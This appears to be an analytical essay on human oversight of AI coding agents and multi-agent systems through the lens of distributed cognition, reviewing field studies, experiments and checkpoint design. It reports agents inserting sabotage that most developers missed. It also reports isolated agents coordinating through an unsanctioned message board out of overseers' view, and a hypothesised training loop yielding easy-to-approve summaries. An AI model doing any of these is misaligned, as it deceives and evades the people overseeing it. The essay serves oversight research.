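Developers also checked code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

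Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the order of the four forms partly reflects the questions. The study is good evidence that these practices exist, but it can't show how common they are or how many errors each one catches.

### Shortcuts in reviewing code

Developers also described shortcuts for reviewing finished work, most of which involved checking something easier to read than the code. Some developers checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Many skimmed summaries or asked the agent to draw a diagram of its changes.

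In distributed cognition terms, reviewing an agent's plan, tests or diagram instead of its code moves the check to a different medium, and reviewers can find only the errors that show up there. A plan won't include a step the agent added later, and tests won't catch a bug in a case nobody thought to test. If the agent draws the diagram, the same misunderstanding may affect both the diagram and the code.

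Another shortcut was to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit", but he also said he was no judge of Go, so he could see all the code without knowing enough to interpret it. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that such agreement may be less reassuring than it appears.

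Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because no one could examine everything the agents produce. That is reasonable, but without a count of the errors people missed, it is hard to know which shortcuts are safe enough to keep.

### How much overseers take in

An overseer can have access to the code and still not read it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use the coding agent Cline. One had less than a year's experience and another more than ten. Each asked Cline for a script that would find an Excel workbook with a sheet called "dashboard" and copy its data. They had no time limit, and afterwards they answered survey questions without looking back at the code.

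All four engineers were attentive while planning the work with Cline, and three checked the files in the folder before they began. Once Cline started writing and running code, two engineers looked away from the laptop, and the most experienced one made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end they mainly checked the Excel file. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

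The engineer who refused to read all of Cline's text still noticed that the output didn't match what he expected, and he corrected it with clearer instructions. Reading less would be more of a problem if an error left the workbook looking right.

This study is preliminary, with four participants and one task. It does not compare them with engineers who wrote the script themselves, some of whom might also forget how many functions it had. Lower engagement near the end does not necessarily mean the participants were tired or neglectful, since they had less to decide once they had approved the plan. Catalan and colleagues plan a larger study with eye tracking, which would show more directly what people read. They base their survey on a theory of learning and do not use distributed cognition.

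People can fail to act on a visible error even when a warning points it out. In a larger experiment, cited in *ParallelPilot*, a 2026 paper by Long, Shi and colleagues, more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94 percent failed to detect it. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted malicious code. The most common reason for missing the sabotage was that people barely reviewed the code.

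### Supervising several agents at once

These difficulties grow when one person runs several agents. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5. Three agents working continuously would therefore produce text about 19 to 26 times as fast as their supervisor could read it. Much of that text doesn't need to be read, but the supervisor has to find the parts that do.

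Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel, most often three. The participants arranged windows across several screens and kept notes on what each agent was doing. They still failed to notice when agents had stopped to ask a question, sometimes for a long time. One participant had forgotten what he had asked an agent to do by the time he returned to its window.

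The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that proposes how to divide the work, records each session and shows every agent's status on one dashboard. They cite Hutchins, and they chose the name partly because airline pilots rely on their instruments instead of tracking everything themselves. They borrow this idea from distributed cognition but don't trace how information moves from one medium to another.

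Sixteen developers tested ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the tool and the other without it. Half the group used the tool first. Each project had six tasks. The ratings are from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
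| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

The tool made people much more aware of when an agent needed them, but they didn't report significantly more success in redirecting it. Nine of the 16 participants found outputs equally easy to verify in both conditions, and the rest were almost evenly divided on which was easier. This supports the idea that observation and control are separate, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement in control.

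Some participants thought the dashboard had a drawback. Without it, they had to switch between windows, which was tedious but forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing. One described relying on the tool as "giving up my internal representation". Another said that when he had a plan in front of him, he tended to keep going and was less likely to inspect an agent's work closely.

The experiment didn't require anyone to review code, and Long and colleagues checked only that completed tasks corresponded to changes in the code. The 63 percent rise in speed therefore doesn't show that people supervised better. The experiment also tested the tool as a whole, so the rise may have come more from the automated planning than from the dashboard.

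### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the *irony of automation*. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to take over.

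They argue that a person who delegates work to an agent stops practising the skills needed to judge it. Because most of the agent's requests are harmless, the person also starts approving them without much thought, which they call approval fatigue. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely.

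The claim about approval fatigue is plausible and fits what developers report. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues' paper presents no new data, and much of what it cites concerns other kinds of automation, chatbots or essay writing. The training loop is a hypothesis. Catalan and colleagues saw engagement fall during a single task, but people may lose interest in a task without losing any ability. Passi is also an author of the laboratory study and of the interviews with developers, so the three works are not fully independent evidence.

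Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow over many steps. This difference explains why agents are harder to oversee, but not why people would get worse at overseeing them. Some evidence suggests that people learn. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot before working without it, six said they later applied what they had learned, for instance by asking which tasks would change the same file. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants also described learning what agents usually get wrong.

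One of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, planting known errors in agents' work and recording how many the overseers catch, could help settle the question. An organisation that did this for months, alongside a comparison group who still did the work themselves, could see whether overseers' performance fell. It would need many planted errors. If an overseer caught 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36 and 81 percent. The errors would also have to resemble real ones, and employees might reasonably object to the surveillance.

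Regular practice without agents and rotation between tasks could protect skill and attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest these two methods but have not measured how well they work for people who oversee agents.

### Cues tied to the task

If overseers can't read everything, a builder has to decide what to show them. Passi and Singh recommend choosing the few cues that would reveal an important failure in time to act. Their example is the laboratory's plot of a walking fly's front legs. Before the agent turns the movements into labels, a biologist can see at a glance whether the two traces alternate, without reading the agent's code or messages.

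ParallelPilot's dashboard uses a different kind of cue, marking agents that have finished, stopped, hit an error or asked a question. These cues help a supervisor decide when to look, but they don't flag an agent that is still working but doing the wrong thing. A cue tied to the task could show that the work itself is wrong, which may be part of what the participants needed to redirect their agents.

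For the crash brief, the approval screen could show the area each figure covers next to the area named in the officer's request, such as "streets with the new limit" beside "towns". This would take a few seconds to read. A program should copy the figure's area from the report's column heading, because an agent that had misread the table might repeat its mistake on the screen.

A cue reveals only the failures that affect it. The leg plot, for instance, doesn't show the one-frame shift. Choosing cues also requires knowing the work, and a builder who sells one agent to biologists, councils and shops can't know all of their work. The builder could instead make it easy for customers to add their own cues.

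### Where each kind of error can be caught

Cues and logs help only if overseers are watching the media the agents use. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The board was outside the overseers' view. An analyst mapping a system therefore has to include any place where one agent can leave something that another can read, even if nobody intended that use.

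The table applies this question of position to each place where errors enter an agent system.

| Where the error enters | Sign it leaves | Who can see it | What can still be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or plan | A question or limit is missing | The person who made the request, if the system shows them the plan | Rewrite the plan before work starts |
| Change of form, such as a table becoming a note | Often nothing in the new version, but a mismatch with the old one | Anyone who has both versions | Correct the note before other agents use it |
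| Handoff | The receiver has to guess a fact it needs | Someone who knows the receiver's task and can read the message | Ask the sender, or run its step again if its context has gone |
| Shared record | Its age, or a conflict with something newer | Someone who knows that the plan changed | Update the record and check work that relied on it |
| Review by other agents | Agreement based on the same evidence | Someone who knows what each reviewer received | Give a reviewer different evidence |
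| Action outside the system | A request for approval, then a sent message or placed order | The approver beforehand, and those affected afterwards | Refuse it beforehand, or try to undo it and repair the harm |
| Unsanctioned channel | Perhaps nothing in the records that overseers normally read | Whoever monitors the wider computer system | Stop the agents, close the channel and find out what they did |

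Mistakes often become easier to see as they become harder to correct. When the planner's questions omit something, the officer has to think of what is missing, but the plan is still easy to change. If the council orders too few road signs, anyone can see the shortage when workers put them up, but by then the supplier may not take the order back.

The people who can see a sign of a problem also may not be able to act on it. A colleague who remembers the May meeting might recognise the outdated decision but never see the order, while the officer who can stop the order doesn't know about the meeting. Telling the officer about the meeting or showing the colleague the order may help more than adding another approval step for either of them.

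### Is another checkpoint worth its cost?

One objection to adding checkpoints is that agents are useful because they work without constant supervision. Each added checkpoint slows the agents down and takes some of the overseer's attention, which may leave less for the others.

Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's orders for road signs is wrong, a wrong order takes ten hours to fix, and the officer who checks the orders catches half of the wrong ones. Each check then saves an average of three minutes of work (600 minutes × 0.01 × 0.5), so a check that takes one minute is worthwhile.

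Suppose the agent also asks permission for every edit to a draft. If edits are wrong as often as orders but each mistake takes only ten minutes to fix, a one-minute check saves an average of three seconds. The extra requests may also make the officer less careful when checking orders. If the officer starts catching only one wrong order in ten, checking an order saves an average of 36 seconds and is no longer worth the minute it takes.

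Although these figures are invented, they show why the objection holds for checkpoints in general but not for all of them. A checkpoint is most valuable before an action that could do serious damage and is hard to undo, provided the overseer can see a sign of the error there. If the approval screen shows no such sign, the officer will catch almost nothing, however carefully they look, and the checkpoint isn't worth even a minute of the officer's time.

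Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to use people's attention more carefully. Agents could work freely within set limits and need explicit approval only for consequential actions. They could present related changes together, so that a person can judge a complete piece of work instead of fragments. Software could check anything that needs no human judgement. Grouping changes suits drafts and code that nobody has used yet, but it doesn't help if an agent has already sent one of the letters in the group.

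They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which takes more time but makes it harder to approve by habit. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that sells agents may therefore have a reason to leave such measures out, even where they would prevent expensive mistakes.

The choice is harder when the agents are reliable. If only 1 order in 10,000 were wrong, the same check would save less than two seconds on average, and an overseer who almost never saw an error would probably become less alert. The council might then do better to check a random sample of orders, or only those above a certain value, though some wrong orders would go through.

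At the town council, the officer might sensibly read the plan, approve anything before it is sent outside the council, and let the agents search and draft without interruption. The officer would still have missed the error in the crash brief unless the approval screen had also shown what each figure covered.

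## Whether the analysis explains failures or only redescribes them

An engineer who had never heard of Hutchins could have suggested giving the crash brief's reviewer the original report. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against using distributed cognition for agent systems:

1. A framework earns its place only if it finds or predicts something that simpler accounts miss.
2. Engineers already have words for what goes wrong, such as logs, interfaces and lost state.
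3. Translating those words into "propagation" and "representational state" therefore adds nothing.

### The sceptic's premises

Under the first premise, a theory has only one use, but *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition* (Halverson, 2002) lists several. A theory can help people describe a setting, name its important features for others, infer things they haven't observed, and guide design.

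Halverson's example comes from a company's telephone hotline. A mortgage lender calls to check that someone works there. The operator, Joan, types the person's social security number into a call record, copies it onto paper, and walks about three metres to a shared terminal to look the person up. Following the number from one medium to the next shows that Joan spends much of the call carrying it between two systems that don't connect. Linking them could remove the walk. But an observant visitor might have suggested the same thing, and Halverson asks, without answering, how much of the approach's success comes from the fieldwork and how much from the theory.

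The first premise is therefore too strict for an approach that people use only to organise their observations, since a checklist can be useful without predicting anything. But the premise is fair when someone claims that distributed cognition explains why agent systems fail, because they should be able to say what would have happened if some part of the system had been different.

The second premise is largely true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "semantic divergence" for cases where parties attach different meanings to the same field names or units, and "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what someone meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that research on software merging distinguishes conflicts in the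 text of two changes from conflicts in what the changes do. Engineers have also found patterns that would interest Seifert and Hutchins. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs and attributes them less to isolated first errors than to failures of repair, verification and agreement.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because distributed cognition has little vocabulary to add. Halverson complains that it names almost none of its concepts beyond representational states. It offers a routine in which the analyst lists the media, follows the content through them, and asks at each step who could have seen a mistake. The routine doesn't depend on calling the system cognitive. According to Blomberg, the philosopher Robert Rupert sees no explanatory benefit in that label.

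But the routine is loosely defined. Halverson quotes Yvonne Rogers's warning that there is no "off-the-shelf" method to follow. A good result may therefore come more from the analyst's skill than from the theory.

A framework from outside engineering can at least direct researchers to something measurable. *CollabSim* (2026), which draws on research into cooperative work, compared how well agents agreed about the state of a task, their partner's intentions and their own plans. In three of four tasks, they agreed most about the state and least about the partner's intentions. Checking only whether the agents described the task in the same way would have missed the weaker agreement about intentions. The differences were small, though, and the experiment doesn't test distributed cognition.

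### A rival that makes predictions

Distributed computing is the study of how several machines can share one job. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (March 2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues apply it to teams of agents. They point out that agents, like networked machines, have only a local view, work at the same time, communicate by messages and sometimes fail. Problems that engineers already understand in networks should therefore appear in agent teams too.

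One prediction comes from Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when more workers join:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel and *s* is the number of workers. Five workers can be at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 0.9, 1.7 times when *p* is 0.5, and 1.2 times when *p* is 0.2.

The researchers tested teams of one to five agents on three coding projects, each with 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In the first experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the second the agents divided the work themselves.

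| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra agents help more when more of the work is parallel | Speedup was greatest for parallel tasks, lower for mixed ones and close to nil for serial ones |
| Agents that divide the work themselves conflict more often | A median of 19 failed tests, against 4 with assigned work |
| They also spend more effort on coordination | More messages, and more rounds in which an agent completed nothing |
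| Teams with assigned work lose more time to slow agents | The slowest agent lagged by a median of 2.64 seconds, against 1.42 when agents divided the work |

The median team with assigned work was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, but the median team that divided its own work was only 0.88 times as fast. On serial tasks, even assigned teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens to work only 1.13 times as fast.

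The predicted order of the speedups could have turned out wrong, so its success is evidence for the theory. The teams also mostly stayed below Amdahl's limit, but this is weaker evidence because they could have been slow for many reasons. The comparison somewhat favours assigned work, since the researchers had already worked out which subtasks depended on which, and no agent had to spend time or tokens on it. Still, the distributed cognition studies of agents described earlier contain no prediction this precise.

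### One failure, two accounts

Suppose the town council wants a web page that lists "the most dangerous streets first", and two agents edit the same program file. One writes the ranking and takes "most dangerous" to mean the most crashes. The other writes the page's heading and takes it to mean the greatest risk to each driver.

Elm Street has 12 crashes a year and 6,000 vehicles a day. Mill Lane has 5 crashes a year and 1,000 vehicles a day, so it has two and a half times as many crashes per vehicle. The finished page wrongly puts Elm Street first under the heading "Where each driver is most at risk".

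If the agents had saved the file at the same moment and one version had erased the other, distributed computing would fully explain the failure. It would also supply a remedy, such as a lock that lets only one agent edit at a time, and predict more of these conflicts in larger teams, because the number of pairs that can conflict rises from one with two agents to ten with five.

But even if the lock works and the agents edit different lines in turn, the page can still be wrong when every copy of the file is identical and the program runs. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a similar limit in a shared editor that guarantees that all agents end up with the same file. The editor had no merge failures, but a manual check of 60 runs found conflicts such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that natural-language messages are ambiguous and that agents can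 make errors of meaning, which traditional models of distributed systems don't cover well.

A distributed cognition analyst would trace the phrase "most dangerous" from the council's request into the two agents' prompts. Both agents received the phrase, but neither received the other's interpretation of it. The officer who approves the page can see the heading but not the formula used to rank the streets. The analyst might therefore suggest that each agent write its interpretation in a shared plan before coding, or that the page show the measure beside each street.

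An automatic test could check that the heading and the ranking use the same measure, and for this page that is probably the better fix. But somebody has to notice that the phrase has two meanings before they can write the test, and following the phrase through the system is one way to notice.

The distributed cognition account leaves out a lot, including how often agents misread each other, how long a repair would take, and whether a third agent would make matters worse. It also can't show whether the agents would use each other's interpretations well if they had them.

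Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this last point in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They wrote pairs of coding requirements that conflict if two agents implement them separately, although one program can satisfy both. One developer might want sorting to ignore capitalization, while another wants an option for descending order. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requirements satisfied them 62 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for two agents that didn't know about each other.

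Widening the agents' horizon of observation was not enough. Telling them about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right subject, but some read messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

Better messages can make a large difference. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had GPT-5.5 write code that used existing functions while a scripted change altered those functions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, even though each change worked alone. Giving the agent an accurate description of the finished change repaired 82 percent of runs. That agent didn't have to negotiate or wait for a reply, which may explain much of the contrast with the agents that exchanged messages. A diagram of which agent can see what would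 not predict this contrast unless it also showed when the information arrives and how complete it is.

Neither experiment shows how common these failures are. Xia and colleagues also tested 417 pairs of real changes that developers had already reviewed, and found only one failure of this kind in 834 runs. The reviews may have removed such conflicts.

### Nardi's objection

Bonnie Nardi argued in *Studying Context* (1996) that distributed cognition treats people and artefacts alike, and so loses sight of what people are trying to do. She preferred activity theory, which starts with people's purposes and treats tools as the means by which they act. A distributed cognition analysis of the council's web page would treat the officer and both agents as components that each gave the goal a new form, even though only the officer has a reason for wanting the page or has to answer to residents for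 it.

Halverson replies that using the same terms for people and artefacts does not make them equal. The shared terms describe what an observer can follow, such as a number being spoken and then typed. They also let an analyst compare a call handled by a person with one handled by software alone. The analysis can also include emotion if it visibly affects the work.

Nardi (2002) wrote in her *Coda and Response to Christine Halverson* that she found no rebuttal in this. She argues that interpretation and imagination cannot be reduced to computation, and that a theory that leaves out awareness and judgement has changed the meaning of "cognition". She says artefacts carry information that people interpret or other artefacts process, as when a furnace responds to a thermostat.

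Language model agents weaken this part of the objection. A furnace doesn't have to interpret "warm", but the ranking agent had to turn "most dangerous" into a formula, and its choice affected the result as much as a person's would have. Whether or not this counts as understanding, an analyst needs to describe it in terms that also fit the officer's choice. Other critics complained that the theory left out how precisely and predictably computers execute programs. That contrast with people is also less useful for a component that may interpret the same phrase differently on another run.

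The point about responsibility is stronger for language model systems. When artefacts only carried out fixed steps, an analyst could usually assume that any interpretation came from a person. In these systems, a choice may come from a program that nobody can discipline or sue, and a diagram of information flow won't show who should answer for it. The analyst has to ask separately whose purpose each step served and who had the authority to change it. Halverson's reply justifies the shared terms but doesn't answer these questions.

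### What agents lack that crews had

A ship's crew had shared training, careers that moved people from one job to the next, personal liability for mistakes, and equipment that changed slowly. Some lessons from ship bridges and cockpits depend on these conditions, while others depend only on how information moves.

| Lesson | What it depends on | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| A reader can't reliably recover a fact missing from everything it can consult | Information only | Yes |
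| Comparing copies won't expose an error they share | Information only | Yes |
| A change of form can hide an error or reveal one | Information, and a reader who knows what to look for | Yes, but the same form may not help a model and a person equally |
| Someone who has done an earlier job can recognise its mistakes | Careers | Only if the builder supplies that knowledge |
| People who overhear a mistake will correct it | Training, duty and liability | Uncertain, even when agents can read each other's messages |
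| Workers find new uses for features of their tools | Long experience with the same equipment | Less likely when the scaffold changes often |

Two agents that run on the same model have more training in common than any two sailors, but this does not guarantee that they share conventions for working together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in coordination games generally could not choose consistently between competing strategies, even when they interpreted the game's terms the same way. A crew settles many such choices through drill and habit before a difficult landing or harbour entry.

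The lessons about experience apply best to the people in an agent system, who still have careers and liability. A council could therefore ask an officer who has compiled crash statistics to review the agents' work, for much the same reason that a former bearing taker makes a good plotter.

### What should outlast current models

Most of the field studies described earlier are too small, and too selective in whom they observed, to show how common a failure is. Nardi objects more generally that distributed cognition defines its unit of analysis anew for each situation. This makes it harder to accumulate comparable cases, however careful the descriptions are.

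The models also change within months, so most percentages in these studies will soon be out of date. Mediratta and colleagues found a weak benefit from communication, which could grow if agents learn to read their messages on time and keep to an agreed design.

The gap between one agent with both requirements and two agents with one each is likely to last longer. It appeared in all seven tested combinations of model and scaffold. In the six with open-weight models, average success on the conflicting requirements fell from 60 percent with one agent to 19 percent with two. A more capable agent may guess better what someone else wants, but it cannot reliably satisfy a requirement it has no way to learn about. Human limits should also persist, because a new model doesn't make an overseer read faster.

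A sceptic can object that these lasting findings are close to truisms, since it is obvious without a theory that a reader can't use information it doesn't have. To answer this, proponents of the approach have to show that analysts who map access to information find failures that other competent analysts overlook.

### A test the approach could fail

Researchers could ask analysts to predict where new, untested agent systems will fail. Every analyst would get the same prompts, code and permissions, and the same amount of time. Half would learn the distributed cognition routine, and the other half would use an engineering list of failure types and the principles of distributed computing. In each half, some analysts would also watch people use the systems and interview them.

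Each analyst would name the steps where errors were most likely to enter, say who could catch them, and propose one repair. The researchers would then run the systems many times, and people who hadn't seen the predictions would locate the errors.

If a typical run has 40 steps and each analyst may name four, random choices would include about 10 percent of the errors. Suppose the engineering group's choices include 35 percent. A score of 36 percent for the distributed cognition group would suggest that the approach adds little, and 25 percent would suggest that it directs analysts to the wrong steps. A score of 50 percent would be good evidence that it finds something the other methods miss, provided the difference held across many analysts and systems. If watching people work raised both groups' scores equally, the fieldwork would explain the improvement, which would help answer Halverson's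 question.

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure, so the researchers should also test the proposed repairs. For example, giving a reviewer the original source should prevent more errors than using the same number of tokens on a second reviewer with the old evidence. If it doesn't, that would count against a central claim of the analysis.

A comparison of analysts should check both groups' predictions against the same list of errors, because the results could be skewed if the researchers looked harder for the failures that one group had predicted. Xia and colleagues had a similar problem. They at first found many conflicts between code changes, but they had run more tests on the combined code than on each change alone. When they ran the same tests throughout and discarded the agents' edits to test files, almost all the conflicts disappeared.

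The choice of systems could also decide the result. Distributed computing would probably do better on systems where agents overwrite files or wait for one another, while distributed cognition would have a better chance where a goal or qualification changes meaning as agents pass it along. The researchers should include both kinds of system and report them separately. If the distributed cognition group had no advantage on either kind, engineers could still use the field observations without the theory.
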